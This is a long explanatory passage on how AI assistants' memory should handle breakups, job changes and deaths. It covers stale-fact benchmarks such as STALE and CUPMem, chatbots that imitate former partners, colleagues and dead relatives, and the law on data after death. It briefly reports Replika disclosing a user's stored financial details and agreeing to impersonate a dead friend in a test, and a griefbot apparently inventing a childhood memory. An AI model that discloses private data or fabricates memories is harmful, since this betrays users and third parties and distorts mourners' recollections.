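*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes such questions, among them how a household has changed over time. It follows invented users through 25 sessions each. In one example, someone called Dani moves in, and later tasks depend on that. A model given the correct memories succeeded on 99% of the test set's 140 memory questions, so the questions are answerable. With five dedicated memory systems, including Mem0, the success rate was 0% to 7%. It was 22% with simple keyword search and 31% when the model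 was given a long stretch of the history.

Keyword search normally works on the original text, while dedicated systems tend to condense it, which probably loses the order of events. The researchers' own system keeps the user's current situation and events in separate files linked by an index, and it succeeded on 55%. It had trained on other users from the same benchmark, which must explain part of its lead.

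Benchmarks differ in whether they require an assistant to replace outdated facts. *DynamicMem* (2026), which tests assistants at several points over 15 months of a user's app records, gives credit only if the assistant has replaced the old value with the current one. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports that removing outdated facts lowered the score on questions about updated facts by 6.4 percentage points in LongMemEval, an older test. The paper attributes the drop to the test's grading, which accepts an answer that gives the old fact alongside the new one. That criticism is fair when a user who has moved asks where to have a parcel sent, but if she asks where she has lived, the answer should include both addresses.

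A dated archive can serve both kinds of question. *TransMem* (2026) describes a record that contains the old state, the new state and what triggered the change. Mara's record might read "lived with Jonas; lives alone; separated in March". The assistant uses only the new state for current questions. But the design fits moves and new jobs better than losses. The paper's instructions for checking such records rule out changes in which something stopped and nothing new took its place, as is the case with many breakups, at least for a while.

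### Rebuilding a former partner from messages

Some people use the messages to recreate the other person. 凤凰网's *分手后最狠的一招* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means roughly "The harshest move after a breakup", describes what users call distilling an ex. They upload chat logs, screenshots of social media posts and photos, and add the ex's nicknames, personality and a timeline of the relationship. One published version, *create-ex*, by the user eramabb8026, imports WeChat, iMessage and text messages and turns them into shared memories and a persona.

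These tools distill thousands of messages into a "skill", a folder of text files that a model reads as instructions. Distillation in machine learning usually means training a small model on the output of a larger one, but here the model's weights don't change. The skill's owner can delete it like any other folder.

Users told 凤凰网's reporter, or wrote online, that the results could be uncanny. One woman saw the chatbot use a nickname that only her ex had used. Some users delayed the replies by a few minutes, as if a person were cooking or working late, and others connected the chatbot to WeChat so that the ex's picture appeared among their contacts again. One user said the tone was about 75% similar, and another found the chatbot easier to placate than the ex. After one woman entered the couple's old arguments, the chatbot produced the apology her ex had never given her.

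Others had worse experiences. After reading more than 100,000 messages from a four-year relationship, one chatbot told its user that she had never loved him. A woman who had used nearly as many messages lost track of what was past and what was present. Another tried to delete her copy but couldn't bring herself to do it. These anecdotes come from people who chose to post, so they don't show whether the tools help or harm most users. The developers warn users against obsession and remind them that the skill reproduces only their memory of a person.

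NDTV's *China's Youth Recreate Ex-Partners Using AI After Breakups, Raising Privacy Concerns* lists emotional dependence and privacy as the main worries. ClawHub's *Ex Skill*, an automated security review of one such tool, warns that the tool can pull messages directly from WeChat and iMessage databases and may handle the encryption keys. The review recommends exporting a chat by hand and blacking out private details first.

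凤凰网 cites lawyers who say that imitations of celebrities and of the dead may infringe personality rights and copyright. Private people in China also have personality rights, so an ex could try the same argument, though a copy that nobody else sees would be hard to discover. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that a Chinese policy in force since July bans AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". The ban may not cover a free tool that someone runs at home, since it applies to services.

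If Mara built an AI copy of Jonas, it would bring his health information, his pet names for her and his way of writing back into use, which would make the table above pointless. Even if she may keep his messages, that doesn't mean she may have a machine write new ones in his name, so an assistant would have good reason to refuse unless Jonas agrees.

### Colleagues as software

The ex-partner tools grew out of one for the workplace. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to keep what a team loses when someone leaves. The tool accepts work chats, documents, code reviews, email archives and screenshots, and writes two files from them. One describes how the person works, such as what they check first when they review code, and the other describes how they communicate. A user can load either file alone, and can correct them by typing, for example, "he would not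 say that".

The software archives the previous version before each correction so the user can restore it. Anyone who wants to remove a colleague's information must therefore delete the archived versions too. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version of the software for relationships, which uses the same workflow, though they acknowledge that it needs stronger assumptions about consent.

The project spread quickly. In April, ForkLog reported that it had over 8,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to software they like. By late May it had about 18,500, and a public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues treat these figures only as a sign of how widely the project has spread, and don't claim that a skill behaves like the person it is based on. Workers have begun to respond with a second tool, described in AI Insight Log's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI*, that strips a worker's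 expertise out of such a skill before the employer gets it.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become ‘skills’*, argue that the law does little to protect a worker's know-how. In their view, paying for labour doesn't transfer the judgment a person has built up through experience. Data protection law covers personal data and copyright covers written works, but know-how fits neither category well. They want workers to have a say in whether an employer encodes their knowledge, and a share of the benefit when it does. The employer would reply that it paid for the documents and needs them to carry on the work. That argument is persuasive for a checklist of review criteria but much weaker for a file that reproduces how Priya jokes, apologises and disagrees, because the company can do the work without that file.

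### When Mara changes jobs

Mara faces the same question from the other side if her assistant has been reading her work email.

| Information | Whose it is | Choice | What the assistant does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title, manager, work address | Mara | Replace | Uses the new ones and keeps the old job as dated history |
| Contacts | Friends are hers; the client list is the old employer's | Keep friends, delete the client list | Can still reach Priya, with her new details |
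| Writing style | Mara | Keep | Writes as she does, without examples from client mail |
| Client secrets | The client and the old employer | Delete | Has no prices, plans or drafts to draw on |
| Reviews of colleagues | The colleague and the old employer | Delete | Cannot repeat what she wrote about Priya's work |

Her duty of confidentiality usually comes from her contract and, in professions such as law and medicine, also from professional rules. Much of it continues after she leaves. She may already have broken it when she connected her work mailbox to a private assistant, because this passed clients' information to a company they had never heard of. Deleting that information on her last day limits the damage but doesn't undo the disclosure.

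Trade secret law is narrower. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law uses a similar test. An employer that encouraged staff to connect their mailboxes to any assistant might struggle to show that it took such steps. The directive also protects employees' freedom to use experience and skills acquired honestly at work, so Mara can still use her sense of what makes a good proposal if she joins a competitor.

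An assistant blurs the line between what a departing employee has learned and what she has copied. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, an English case from the 1980s, a sales manager left to start a rival business selling chickens from vans, and the Court of Appeal let him use what he knew about customers, routes and prices. But English courts have held since 1895 that an employee may not copy a customer list to use after leaving. A memory store that has indexed ten years of client mail is much closer to the copied list. So is an adapter if it can reproduce the clients' details, even though nobody can find the names by inspecting it.

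Writing style is therefore less simple than it looks in the table. The style is Mara's, but an adapter that learned it from work email was also trained on the clients' information. She would be safer training a new adapter on her private email, or keeping a short written description of how she writes and checking it for names.

Who owns the assistant as a whole depends partly on who set it up. If it runs on the employer's account, the employer controls it and can keep or delete it, subject to data protection law. If Mara pays for it herself, she owns the account, but not necessarily everything in it. In Britain and the United States, the employer normally owns the copyright in emails employees write for their job, while in Germany the employee keeps the copyright and the employer gets the right to use them.

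Courts don't always need to decide who owns information before ordering access to it. In 2013 the Court of Appeal in London ordered a former chief executive, Philip Adkins, to let the shipping company Fairstar inspect business emails on his own computer. The court relied on his duties as the company's agent and didn't decide whether anyone can own the content of an email. A court could reason similarly about a memory store. It is less certain how a court would treat model weights, though the EU directive lets courts order the destruction of electronic files "containing or embodying" a trade secret, and an adapter is an electronic file.

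Deleting everything on the last day can also be a mistake. If Mara is in a dispute with her employer, or expects one, destroying relevant messages may count against her, so she should ask a lawyer before she deletes anything. The directive exempts people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, but the exemption doesn't cover keeping a general archive of client mail in case it becomes useful. The simplest protection is to give work its own memory store and adapter from the first day, so she can hand over or delete both without touching her private messages.

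## What to keep and who decides after a death

Mara's father has died, and her assistant still has his messages. She can decide what happens to them. When Mara dies, her assistant will still hold information about her and the 200 people who wrote to her, and somebody else will have to decide what to keep.

### After her father's death

On the day Mara's father dies, the assistant should stop reminding her to ring him on Sundays, suggesting presents for him, and recommending a call to him when she sounds low. It should also drop him as her emergency contact and refer to him in the past tense. Google admits that Gemini can miss a death in the family, so Mara should tell the assistant herself. She may still want to mark his birthday, which the assistant can ask about some weeks later. If she is settling his estate, the assistant should treat the details of his bank, landlord and insurer as current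 until she has finished.

Almost everything else can wait, and Mara can archive and restrict her father's messages for now. After the breakup, facts that concerned just Jonas stayed in the assistant only if there was a reason to keep them. That rule works badly for a dead parent, because her father's stories and advice may matter more to Mara now that she can't ask him for them.

An assistant that automatically deleted its records of people when they died could do irreversible harm. It might have misread a condolence message about a neighbour, or destroy the only copy of something the family wants. Families have gone to court over a dead relative's messages. CNIL's *Our Data After Us* (2025), a report by the French data protection authority, recounts the case of Justin Ellsworth, an American soldier who died in the Iraq war. His family sued Yahoo in 2004 for access to his email. The judge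 let Yahoo withhold Ellsworth's login details but ordered it to provide the contents of his emails, which the family received on a CD-ROM and, after a second complaint, on paper.

### Talking to an imitation

Mara could also use the messages to build a chatbot that imitates her father, as some people do with former partners. Researchers call a chatbot that imitates a dead person a deadbot or griefbot. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to one for at least a month. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. Participants supplied the material themselves, such as memories, favourite phrases and voice recordings.

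Most said the conversations brought relief. One woman had felt guilty ever since she thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the imitation, she felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another had tried to talk about her grandfather's death with a friend, who told her what's done is done.

The imitations also affected what people remembered. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Another showed an old photo to her AI grandmother, which replied that the day had been windy and that she, then a girl, had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had invented it. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published in November, according to SmarterArticles'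 *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026).

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that spoke as the dead person with one that spoke about them in the third person. Sixteen bereaved people chatted with each version for about 20 minutes. A researcher relayed their messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies. GPT-4's only information about the dead person was what the participant had told the team.

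One participant said the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real". Many worried about dependence, though usually for someone else. One woman feared that her brother, who kept asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, would become addicted to looking for an answer.

The third-person version did not reliably create distance, since several participants began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" straight away. They also cared more about whether a reply sounded right than whether it was accurate. One man stopped believing in the imitation after one greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the chatbot had the background right. A mourner may therefore be least likely to catch an error like the scarf, a false memory told in the right tone of voice.

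These studies show that some people find comfort in such chatbots. They can't show whether the chatbots help or hinder grief, because neither had a comparison group or followed people over time, and both recruited people open to the idea. Beauchemin (2026), however, in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the chatbot platform Character.AI, one user compared the practice to talking at a grave and another called it "nasty as hell". Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, argues that these chatbots can damage mourners' wellbeing by interfering with grief, which changes over time as a person moves between accepting and denying the loss.

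Mara can get much of the benefit of an imitation of her father, at less risk, if her assistant quotes his real messages, with their dates, and writes no new ones. If she still wants an imitation, she should keep it separate from the assistant's memory store. Otherwise the assistant may save a detail the imitation made up, such as a scarf, as a fact about her childhood.

### Who decides when Mara dies

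The GDPR lets each member state set its own rules for the data of the dead. CNIL counts eleven that have adopted specific rules since the regulation took effect. Denmark applies the GDPR for ten years after a death. In Estonia, a person's consent remains valid for ten years after death, or twenty if they died as a minor, unless they decided otherwise. Spain lets relatives and heirs see, correct and delete the data unless the dead person forbade it.

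France has let people leave instructions for their data after death since 2016. Under Article 85 of its data protection act, Mara could say who may see her data, how long to store it and what to erase. She could give instructions about one service to the company that runs it, or general ones to a certified third party. As of October 2025, the government had not issued the decrees needed to set up the central register for general instructions, and CNIL suggests using a notary instead. If Mara left no instructions, her heirs could close her accounts and obtain what they need to settle the estate, along with anything resembling family memorabilia.

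Germany treats an account as part of the inheritance. In 2018 its Federal Court of Justice ruled in favour of the parents of a fifteen-year-old girl who had been killed by a train. They wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had been suicidal. Facebook gave them a PDF of more than 14,000 pages, and in 2020 the court ruled that they could browse the account itself as their daughter had, but not post or write messages from it. By the same reasoning, Mara's heirs could ask to browse her chats and stored memories in her account instead of getting a copy, but perhaps not to put new questions to the assistant.

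Most American states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law. The technology blog veda.ng cites 2025 counts of 48 states and Washington, DC. Under the act, a choice the user made in the provider's own online tool takes priority, followed by a will or similar document, and then the provider's terms of service. Without the user's consent or a court order, an executor gets a catalogue of the user's communications but not their contents.

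The Act gives executors easier access to ordinary computer files than to communications, and its drafters did not have AI assistants in mind. A memory entry that summarizes Jonas's message might count as the content of a communication or as a file, and so might an adapter. If a court treated them as files, Mara's executor could read a summary of a message that the law stops them from reading.

Newer rules on AI don't fill this gap. The EU's AI Act has required many systems to label synthetic audio and other generated content since August 2026, but a label doesn't determine who inherits a model. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles "existing persons". *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes this wording as a gap in protection for the dead. A chatbot that only wrote like Mara would fall outside the definition anyway. Since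 January 2025, California has let heirs sue over unauthorised digital replicas in films and sound recordings, but only if the dead person's voice or likeness had commercial value.

### What the providers' settings cover

Since American law puts the provider's own tool first, a missing tool matters. According to van Kempen and colleagues and veda.ng, the main options are these:

| Provider | What Mara can arrange | What it leaves out |
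|---|---|---|
| Apple | A legacy contact with an access key and a death certificate can get her photos, messages, notes and device backups | Stored passwords and payment cards |
| Google | Up to ten people can download products she chooses, such as Gmail and Photos, after a period of inactivity | The help pages don't list Gemini's memory |
| Facebook | A legacy contact can manage her memorial page | Private messages |
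| Microsoft | A trusted contact can read her OneDrive files | The page doesn't list Copilot's memory |
| OpenAI | No published procedure | ChatGPT's chats and memories |
| Anthropic | No published procedure | Claude's chats and memories |

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had built ChatGPT's memory for "multi-year time horizons", so the lack of a procedure for when a user dies will affect more families over time. Relatives may log in with the dead person's password. CNIL's *UX Post-Mortem* (2025) found that with some services, logging in this way is the only way to close the account.

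Van Kempen and colleagues tested what happens then. They set up three accounts on ChatGPT and three on Replika, a companion app, and gave the chatbots invented personal details, including a credit card number. A day later they asked questions such as whether the chatbot would hand over the data of a friend who had died. ChatGPT refused to reveal personal data or imitate the friend, but indicated that it could delete the history without proof of death. Replika disclosed personal and financial information and agreed to imitate the friend. The test was small, and a chatbot's answer about deletion is poor evidence of what the company would do.

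None of these settings mentions adapters. If Mara's adapter is on her laptop, it goes to whoever inherits the laptop. An heir who finds a box of letters can return Jonas's to him unread, but can't remove his messages from the adapter. If Mara and Jonas have a young daughter who inherits everything, Jonas, as her surviving parent, might manage the account and have access to what Mara wrote about him.

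Mara should therefore leave written instructions that name the person in charge and list which original messages they may read or pass on. She should also ask them to delete the adapter, unless she has a good reason to keep it. She can put the same wishes in her will, next to those about her email, though a provider without a procedure for such requests may still make her executor go to court. Her living correspondents keep their own rights against the provider after her death.

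### Whether the dead have to agree

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish three roles in a deadbot. The data donor is the person it imitates, the data recipient has the donor's messages, and the service interactant talks to the deadbot. They want companies to get consent from both the donor and the interactant, allow only adult users, and have a considerate procedure for retiring a deadbot. The interactant's consent matters because unwanted messages from a deadbot can leave survivors feeling "stalked by the dead", a phrase that van Kempen and colleagues quote.

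Applied strictly, the rule would forbid imitations of nearly everyone who has died so far. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) describes an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018. His parents made it so that it could speak to journalists and members of Congress in favour of gun reform. Joaquin could not have agreed, because the technology did not exist. Knowing what someone believed doesn't give anyone permission to write new sentences in his name, and members of Congress couldn't ask Joaquin whether he meant them. These objections hold even if, as a defender of the project could say, his parents knew him better than anyone and the cause was worthwhile.

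A more basic objection is that mourners can suffer and the dead can't, so a daughter's comfort should outweigh a wish her father may never have had. But people care during their lives about what happens after they die, and the law enforces wills for that reason. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja similarly bases privacy after death on a person's autonomy. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan, many of whom wanted their data deleted after death. Only about 20% would allow its commercial use, even if they were paid while alive.

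Even someone who agrees in advance can't know what a later model will do with their messages. Van Kempen and colleagues suggest limiting consent to a stated purpose and a fixed period, such as five or ten years, after which the company would have to renew the consent or delete the data.

The case for requiring consent is strongest when a company sells the imitation or other people see it. It is weak when Mara searches messages her father sent her, because he wrote them for her to read. A private imitation falls in between. Her father's silence is neither consent nor refusal, but she should at least respect any objection he expressed while he was alive.

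### Her brother's medical history

Suppose Mara's father once wrote to her, "Your brother's test was positive. Same heart trouble as mine, so he starts tablets on Monday." In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scheme, her father is the donor and Mara is both recipient and interactant. Her brother has no role, though the message is mostly about his health. Even if Mara and her father both agreed to everything, the assistant could still reveal her brother's diagnosis to anyone who used it.

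Her brother is alive, so he can make the same demands of the provider as Jonas can. His protection may also cover his father's diagnosis. CNIL cites a 2007 opinion in which Europe's data protection authorities held that information about a dead person can still be protected if it also concerns a living one. They gave the example of a dead mother who had haemophilia, whose son has it too because the gene is on the X chromosome.

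Mara's brother may also have a say as an heir. *La mort à l'ère numérique* (2024), a Swiss study of digital death, treats a dead person's chats, letters and emails as copyright works. If he and Mara inherited the copyright together, he could object to a chatbot trained on their father's letters. A court might, however, find a two-line text message too short to protect.

If each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the condition, Mara may have it too, and her doctor will ask about her family. She should delete her brother's test result and treatment from the assistant, and keep her father's diagnosis for use only in questions about her own health. Someone could still infer her brother's risk from that entry, so she should ask him whether he minds her keeping it.

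## Noticing a change and retiring outdated facts

Mara's choices about what to delete, replace, archive or restrict take effect only once the assistant detects that something has changed, and often nobody tells it. After the breakup, she may never type "Jonas is no longer my partner". She looks for one-bedroom flats near her office, halves her weekly shop and asks for recipes for one. A friend would soon infer the breakup, but the assistant may go on planning weekends for two. Google warned of this fault when it mentioned divorces.

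### Why search brings back old facts

A model can still retrieve an outdated fact after the new one has been recorded. Suppose the memory store holds two entries, "Mara lives with Jonas on Mill Street" and "Mara lives on Canal Street", and she asks where to have a parcel sent. Both entries match her question about equally well, because both are about where she lives and an embedding captures what a text is about but not whether it is still true.

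*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, embedding search ranked an outdated value first for 53% of questions about the current value.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current value first 92.5% of the time, up from 46.4%, but the answers did not reliably improve. The old value was still in the prompt next to the new one. Of the two language models that answered from these results, one fell from 55.8% to 32.9% correct and the other rose from 61.1% to 67.7%. Printing the year beside each entry raised both models to about 95% correct, and keeping old values out of the search results raised them to about 98%. Showing dates takes less work, but it relies on the dates being right.

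### Direct and knock-on invalidation

A new message can make an old fact wrong directly or indirectly. Suppose Mara writes, "I've hung curtains in my studio flat, and there's just about room for me." This directly invalidates the entry that she lives with Jonas, because both are about her living arrangements. It also casts doubt on the entries that Jonas takes in her parcels and that she can use his car on Saturdays. These indirect effects are harder to detect because her message mentions neither parcels nor cars.

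Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test around this distinction, with direct invalidation as Type I and knock-on invalidation as Type II. In both types, a new message m, combined with common knowledge K, implies that an old belief v is false:

m ⊨_K ¬v.

Nobody in the conversation says outright that v has ended. In one Type II example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg.

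The test has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote them, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results. Each scenario hides the old and the new message in 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens in all. Three questions follow, which makes 1,200 altogether:

- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
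- **Application:** can you suggest a way for me to get to work this week?

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers. The memory systems in the lower half all used GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

| System | Overall | Recognition: direct | Recognition: knock-on | False premise: direct | False premise: knock-on | Application: direct | Application: knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
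| Gemini-3.1-pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| LiCoMemory | 7.6 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
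| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| A-mem | 5.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 55.2% overall. It recognised 92% of direct changes when asked about them, yet accepted the outdated premise in 70% of the same scenarios. The false-premise questions are the least like Mara's own use, because she knows she has separated. They are closer to a request from a relative who hasn't heard, or from an automatic reminder. The application questions matter most to her, and the best model failed those for 29% of direct changes and 45% of knock-on changes. Newer models may do better, since none of the models tested is among today's best.

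Most memory systems did no better than GPT-4o-mini reading the history itself. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best existing system, often retrieved the new information without using it. For application questions, its search results included the new message 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases still failed. The problem began when LightMem saved the new message. The old entry was among the three it compared with the new one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

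A language model graded the answers in STALE, and its grades matched human grades on 95.8% of a sample of 240. A bigger limitation is that something has changed in every scenario. A system that treated every old fact as expired would do well on the recognition questions, so STALE can't measure how often an assistant would infer a breakup that never happened.

### What CUPMem does differently

CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, decides what has expired when it saves a message, and not when a question comes in. It goes through four steps:

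1. A model picks out statements about the user's current situation and files each in a slot, such as "living arrangement", within one of ten areas of life.
2. The software collects old entries that the change might affect. It looks in the same area of life, in others that a model expects the change to reach, and among a few entries from elsewhere.
3. A model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
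4. When the user asks something, only active entries can serve as current facts. Stale ones remain available as history.

The "unknown" option suits a breakup after which Mara has no new partner.

With the same language model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognition and false-premise questions. On application questions it scored only 32% and 43%, lower than Gemini-3.1-pro with no memory system. It also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its slots are fixed in advance, so an unusual fact may not fit any of them.

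CUPMem relies on a model's common sense to find knock-on effects. *PACMI* (2026) describes an alternative that follows recorded links from a changed memory to the memories that depend on it. This method is only as reliable as those links. If nobody recorded that the parcel arrangement depended on living with Jonas, the software won't find the arrangement when that living situation changes.

Even a correct memory doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a reply can depend on an old fact without stating it. A weekend plan may include a double room and a drive in Jonas's car without mentioning Jonas. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had GPT-5.5 check draft answers for outdated assumptions. When it checked only what the drafts stated or took for granted, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of recognition cases and all false-premise cases, but only 38% of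 application cases.

Sun and He's system therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life, testing the draft against each change and rewriting the draft where they conflict. On STALE it scored 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version and 39.5% for the unchecked drafts. These figures aren't directly comparable with CUPMem's 68.0%, because a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the drafts and a different model graded them.

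### Replacement by key

A simpler way to retire old facts is to give each one a key, a label for the slot it fills, such as "Mara / partner" or "Priya / employer". Suppose Priya writes that she has started at a new company:

1. The software extracts the value, here the company's name, and assigns the key "Priya / employer".
2. It looks for an active fact with the same key.
3. If the value is the same, it only notes that the fact has come up again.
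4. If the value is different, it closes the old fact and opens the new one.
5. Later searches cover only active facts.

Each fact f has an interval [a_f, b_f) during which the store treats it as active. A new fact starts with b_f = ∞. When a replacement arrives at time u, the software sets both the old fact's b_f and the new fact's a_f to u. If it applies updates one at a time, each key can have at most one active value.

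Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested this on invented messages about meeting times, rooms and deadlines. They gave the same facts to two memory stores, one of which ignored the keys, and then ran 1,200 unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". An outdated value appeared in 70.3% of the prompts without keys, usually beside the current one, and in none of the prompts with correct keys. A small language model then completed 240 of the messages, giving only the right value in 92.9% of cases with keys and 70.4% without.

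The researchers had revised 80% of the facts, far more than would change in most people's lives. In a calculation that assumed 70% of facts never change, the share of prompts containing the current value and no wrong ones was 87.7% with keys and 60.3% without.

### When the key is wrong

These results depend on every update getting the right key. A missed merge occurs when two values for the same slot get different keys. The store might then keep both "Mara / partner: Jonas" and "Mara / relationship status: single" as active facts. A false merge puts a value in the wrong slot. If Mara writes that Priya is her new partner on a client project, the software could file Priya under "Mara / partner" and close the entry for Jonas, even though Mara and Jonas are still together.

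Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately introduced both missed merges and false merges. When 5% of updates missed their merge, 10.0% of prompts contained an outdated value, and when 20% did, 37.0% of prompts contained one. False merges removed the current value for 6.1% of questions at an error rate of 5% and for 22.5% at a rate of 20%. These are worse because they leave no sign of the error. After a missed merge, the right answer is still in the prompt next to the wrong one, but after a false merge, search no longer finds it.

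Language models made the worse error, choosing the wrong slot, more often than a set of fixed rules did. On 1,268 reworded messages, the rules missed 245 keys but never chose a wrong slot. Four language models missed only 5 to 25 keys but put 13 to 93 messages in the wrong slot. They also left fewer prompts with the current value and no wrong ones, between 56.0% and 64.4%, compared with 78.1% for the rules.

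Open conversation is much harder because nobody supplies a list of slots. Deng and Sinchaisri took 32 questions about updated facts from LongMemEval and had models invent the keys. In one run, 1,198 messages received 1,025 different keys. The best method gave the old and new messages the same key in only two of the 32 cases (6.2%). The sample is small and the models are modest, but replacement by key clearly can't be the only safeguard for messages as varied as Mara's. It suits facts with a fixed format, such as addresses and job titles.

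Messages that arrive out of order can also restore outdated facts. If Mara imports an old phone backup after the breakup, a two-year-old message arrives last and could lead the model to treat Jonas as her partner again. In the tests, delivering 30% of the message histories out of order cut the share of clean prompts from 87.7% to 74.7%. Ordering updates by the date on the message eliminated the drop.

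Some products can replace outdated facts but don't use that ability. In a test on 150 facts, Murshed found that Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its standard search didn't use the marks. With its default settings, Graphiti ranked the current value first for 34.7% of questions. This rose to 83.3% when the search used the marks. The newer of the two Mem0 releases tested no longer included the step that updates old memories.

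Because a closed fact stays in the store and can resurface, replacement doesn't satisfy a request for deletion.

### People who share a name

Keys also have to identify the right person. In Deng and Sinchaisri's main test, where some people shared a first name, 12.1% of prompts contained a fact about the wrong person. They cut this to 3.2% with a scoring rule that favoured the person Mara is writing to, people connected with that person, and people who had come up recently.

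A stricter rule, which kept only facts about the person she is writing to, eliminated the error but found just 2.0% of the facts about anyone else. Neither rule can separate two people stored under exactly the same name. Three of the ten long conversations in LoCoMo, a public dataset, have a speaker called John. For questions about speakers who share a name, 54.3% of prompts included something from a namesake's conversation.

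If Mara also has a colleague called Jonas, the model could confuse him with her former partner and mention the partner's medication in an email to the colleague. It could also retire facts about the wrong Jonas after the breakup. To prevent this, the model should attach facts to an email address or phone number wherever there is one.

One person with several names causes the opposite problem. In Murshed's tests, a system that matched full names ranked the current value first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later messages used short forms. Approximate matching raised this to 71.4%, and to 83.1% when the software also applied it to the question. Approximate matching would still miss nicknames and "my ex", so Mara's assistant needs a list of the names and phrases she uses for each person.

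### When the records change

Sometimes nobody tells the assistant that something has changed. When Mara starts a new job, her contact card, calendar and email signature change, and facts the assistant derived from the old records become wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting that a source has changed from repairing the derived fact, and both steps have to succeed.

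The researchers generated twelve months of email, chats, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes for each of 20 invented people. A model derived 48 facts about each person. It could read 42 of them, such as an employer or a city, directly from the records. It had to calculate the other six using the person's own rules, such as counting someone as an important contact after a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks. The researchers then changed the records behind about a fifth of the facts, for example by giving someone a new job or moving a meeting.

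The share of changed facts that the assistant gets right is

U = (1 − m)r + ma,

where m is the share of changes it misses, r is the share of repairs that are correct, and a is the share of missed facts that it answers correctly anyway. Detection therefore helps only to the extent that r is higher than a.

The small model Qwen3.5-9B did fairly well on facts it could read off a record. It got 83.7% of the changed facts right with no change detection, and 89.1% of the repairs right with nearly complete detection. For facts it had to calculate, the figures were 10.2% and 16.3%. Even when the software noticed a change, the model usually worked out the wrong answer again. After a job change, Mara's new employer would probably be correct, but the list of people she works with most probably would not.

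Ordinary code that applied the person's rule to the records got 99.7% of the calculated facts right. A model can write much of this code itself, and programs written by Qwen3.5-9B scored 57 percentage points higher than its direct answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right without a program, but it had to read every relevant record each time.

An obvious way to detect outdated facts is to link each fact to the records the model cited for it and recheck the fact when one of those records changes. This missed 16.9% of the changed facts, mostly because a relevant record arrived later. For example, Mara's first meeting with her new manager isn't among the records behind the old list of colleagues, so it wouldn't trigger a recheck. Some facts change even when no record does, such as when a task becomes overdue, so the software also has to check the date.

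### Letting facts expire

A system can give a fact an expiry date without inferring anything about Mara's life. *Fortunate Recall* sorts facts into categories that fade at different speeds. The half-life is four days for travel details and similar arrangements, five for obligations and eight for hobbies. Without other adjustments, a fact with half-life h keeps a weight of 2^(−t/h) after t days, so a hobby would fall to about 7% of its original weight after a month. Frequent use slows the decline. Some facts expire after an event instead, such as "Flight at 6am tomorrow" once the plane has left.

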